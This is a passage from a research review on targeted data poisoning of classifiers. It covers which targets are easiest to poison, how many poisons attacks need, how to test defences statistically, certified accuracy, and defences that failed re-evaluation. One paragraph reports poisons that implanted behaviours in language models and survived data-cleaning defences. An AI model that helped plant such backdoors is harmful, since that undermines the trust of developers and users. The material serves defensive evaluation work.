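| Poisons | Share | Success rate, high-EPA dogs | Success rate, low-EPA dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 0.963 | 0.988 |
| 375 | 0.75% | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| 250 | 0.5% | 0.738 | 0.963 |
| 125 | 0.25% | 0.588 | 0.950 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.263 | 0.662 |

With 500 poisons, nearly every attack succeeds in both groups. A straight line between the last two rows suggests that about 100 poisons are enough for a 50% success rate on the high-EPA dogs. Fewer than 50 are enough for the low-EPA dogs.

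In a separate test on high-EPA targets, increasing the budget from 500 to 2,500 poisons raised the success rate only from 64% to 73%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes mostly from the target. It could also come from gradient matching, which crafts all its poisons for one set of weights, so a different attack might make better use of the larger budget.

### How well EPA predicts success

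EPA separates the extremes better than it predicts success on ordinary targets. For 200 random airplanes, its correlation with gradient matching's success rate was −0.144, so it accounts for about 2% of the variation. For bullseye polytope, the correlation was −0.511, so it accounts for about 26%.

Computing EPA requires the correct label, which a developer doesn't have for new inputs. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested the share of answers that agree with the most common answer, whether or not it is correct. The correlations were weaker, at −0.095 and −0.390. With 200 targets, a correlation of −0.095 could easily be due to chance.

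EPA did not reliably predict attack success on Tiny ImageNet. With 50 poisons among 100,000 images and one of the adversarial labels, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of high-EPA targets, 84% of medium-EPA targets and only 25% of low-EPA targets. Xu and colleagues suggest that 500 images per class are too few for the networks to learn the classes well, so their predictions fluctuate during training. The number of classes may also matter, because the prediction for a low-EPA image can shift among many of the 200 labels, while the attack succeeds only if the network outputs one particular label.

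Two other measures also depend on the adversarial label. The *poisoning distance* is the size of the smallest single training step on the mislabelled target that makes a clean network give the adversarial label. The second measure is a lower bound on the number of poisons needed to produce the network that results from this step, which Xu and colleagues calculate by applying the reachability condition to that network. For each class of target, they compared the adversarial labels with the highest and lowest success rates. Each measure correctly predicted the easier label in eight of the ten classes.

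The average lower bounds in this comparison were between 0.04% and 0.34% of the training set, or about 20 to 170 images, so the attacks used at least three times as many poisons as the bounds. However, each bound applies only to one altered network and assumes that training continues until all the gradients cancel out, which 40 passes do not guarantee. For dogs and the label with the highest success rate, the average bound was about 120 images, yet attacks with 50 images succeeded on two-thirds of the low-EPA dogs, so the measure is better suited to ranking labels than to estimating how many poisons an attack needs.

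### Which targets should count

Xu and colleagues propose scoring attacks on the targets with the highest EPA. They argue that security depends on the worst case, and that an attack that works only on easy targets doesn't show the real threat. Hard targets are better for comparing attacks, because most attacks succeed on easy ones and get scores too similar to rank.

For a defender, however, the worst case is the easiest target. Someone who wants a shop's classifier to mislabel any one of a thousand banned products will choose the one that takes the fewest poisons, so a defence that protects only the other 999 won't stop them. A competitor who wants to block one company's email can't switch to an easier target, so what matters is how many poisons that email takes. A defence test should therefore report results for easy targets separately, along with the average for attackers whose targets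 are fixed. Xu and colleagues advise defenders to concentrate on low-EPA inputs, for example by having people inspect them or by using certified defences.

### Accurate classifiers can be easier to poison

Vulnerability to poisoning also depends on the type of classifier. Gao and colleagues trained several types on 60,000 handwritten digits and added up to 100 copies of each target, all with the label that the classifier considered second most likely. Neural networks were the most accurate without poisons but were also more vulnerable to this attack. Nearest-neighbour classifiers that used 200 or 500 neighbours were less accurate at first but lost less accuracy under attack. They still classified about 80% of the digits correctly when the attacker could replace 100 training examples.

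Gao and colleagues suggest that classifiers that fit their training data closely also fit the false copies. They tested randomly switching off inputs during training and penalising large weights, two common ways to discourage close fitting. Both improved accuracy on clean data, but networks trained with either method did worse under attack than networks trained without them.

This result is compatible with the findings on EPA because Gao and colleagues compared different classifiers, whereas Xu and colleagues compared targets for the same classifier. A more accurate network can be easier to poison than a simpler one, even though the inputs it classifies most consistently are still its safest. The experiment with digits also relied on false labels, so it doesn't show that accurate networks are more vulnerable to clean-label attacks.

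### What a defence test needs

A test should include an attacker who knows the defence and designs the poisons to get past it. Data augmentation, for example, stopped most gradient-matching attacks until Geiping and colleagues used it while crafting the poisons. Hong and colleagues warn that defences tested only against existing attacks may fail against adaptive ones.

The test also needs a range of budgets. A single budget of 500 poisons can't show whether a defence raises the required number from 50 to 400, because the attack succeeds in both cases. Reporting the number of poisons at which half of the attacks succeed, with and without the defence, would be more informative. The range should include large budgets too, but more poisons do not always make an attack stronger. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports that attacks seem to fail when the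 poisoned share is either too low or too high.

Models give some targets the adversarial label even without poisoning. To find and exclude these targets, the tester can train networks on clean data, with and without the defence, but otherwise in the same way as the poisoned ones. If a defence makes the model less accurate, these clean runs show how many apparent attack successes are ordinary mistakes. They also measure the model's normal accuracy, which testers should report for every defence because a defence can stop attacks by making the model nearly useless.

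The number of targets determines how precise the result can be. If an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ independent targets, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If an attack succeeds on 50% of 100 targets, the standard error of the success rate is 5 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about ±10 points. The margin for the difference between two defences, each tested on its own 100 targets, is about ±14 points. Reducing the margin for one defence to ±5 points takes nearly 400 targets. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, the original papers on feature collision and convex polytope attacks used only 30 and 50 trials per experiment.

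Training several networks for each target is useful because an attack may succeed with one set of random starting weights and fail with another. But these runs are not independent, since an attack on an easy target is likely to succeed in all of them. The results for dogs are consistent with a test of ten targets per group and eight networks per target. For low-EPA dogs and 50 poisons, the standard error is about 5 points if the 80 runs are treated as independent, but about 12 points if it is calculated from the actual spread between targets. With fixed computing power, adding targets therefore improves the estimate of the average more than adding networks does. More networks are better for estimating how vulnerable one particular target is.

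### Certified accuracy and attack failure

Certified defences have their own score. Gao and colleagues define certified accuracy at a budget of $b$ as the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $b$. This is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack within the budget. Accuracy under one tested attack is an upper limit on accuracy under the strongest possible attack, because a better attack might change more predictions:

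$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under the strongest attack} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under the tested attack}.$$

An attack counts as failed whenever the target doesn't get the adversarial label, even if the target gets some other wrong label. The share of attacks that fail can therefore be higher than the model's accuracy.

For example, Hong and colleagues tested a run-off vote of 250 models against gradient matching with 500 altered images. The attack failed 90% of the time, although the vote's accuracy was only 70%. The 90% applies only to this attack, which was not designed to defeat a vote. The defence's certified accuracy for 500 alterations is zero, but only because the proof can never cover more than 125 changes with 250 models.

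In poisoning, the gap between a defence's certified accuracy and its accuracy under practical attacks is very wide, so neither score is a good estimate of how the defence would perform against the strongest attacker. The gap can be much smaller in evasion, where Hong and colleagues note that practical attacks on a model defended by diffusion denoising bring its accuracy to within a few percentage points of the certified limit.

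Papers also have to report certified accuracy at several poison budgets. A partition vote with few models is usually more accurate without poisons, but one with more models can certify predictions against more poisons, so which is better depends on how many poisons the defender expects.

### Defences that failed later tests

Several re-evaluations published in 2025 and 2026 found that defences worked less well than their developers had claimed. Most of these re-evaluations concern other kinds of poisoning.

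Machine unlearning methods aim to remove the influence of chosen training examples without retraining the whole model. Their developers often suggest using them against poisoning. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested existing methods on several types of poisoning and found that they failed to remove the effects. In the version published in 2025, they say that the methods show some promise but currently offer little benefit over retraining. For a defender who has found the poisons, deleting them and retraining is therefore still the better option.

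*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, found no common standard for the share of data to poison. Researchers typically used low shares, which favours the defences, and many did not report how often the attack succeeded without a defence. In the review's own experiments, many defences weakened sharply on CIFAR-100 even with modest poisoning, and most were fragile on ImageNet. Many defences also lowered accuracy when there was no attack.

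In other studies, new attacks defeated existing defences. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) implanted behaviours in language models with poisons that survived 11 defences applied to the training data, including one in which another model paraphrased every training example. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) bypassed defences for models that predict numbers instead of labels. They propose scoring each attack on both its effect and how easily a defender could detect it, because an attacker can usually trade some effect for stealth, or the reverse. Their defence works better than earlier ones when the attack is stealthy and uses a substantial number of poisons, so it may help little against an attack that needs only a few.

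For attacks on a single prediction, the closest equivalent is the comparison by Hong and colleagues, in which adversarial training hardly weakened the bullseye polytope attack and the Deep k-NN filter missed most of the gradient-matching poisons. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* later reported a better result for filters, a statistical test that can detect gradient matching, but the test's developers ran that evaluation themselves.

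Certificates need checking too, because a proof can contain a mistake, like the one in the 2023 analysis of differentially private training.
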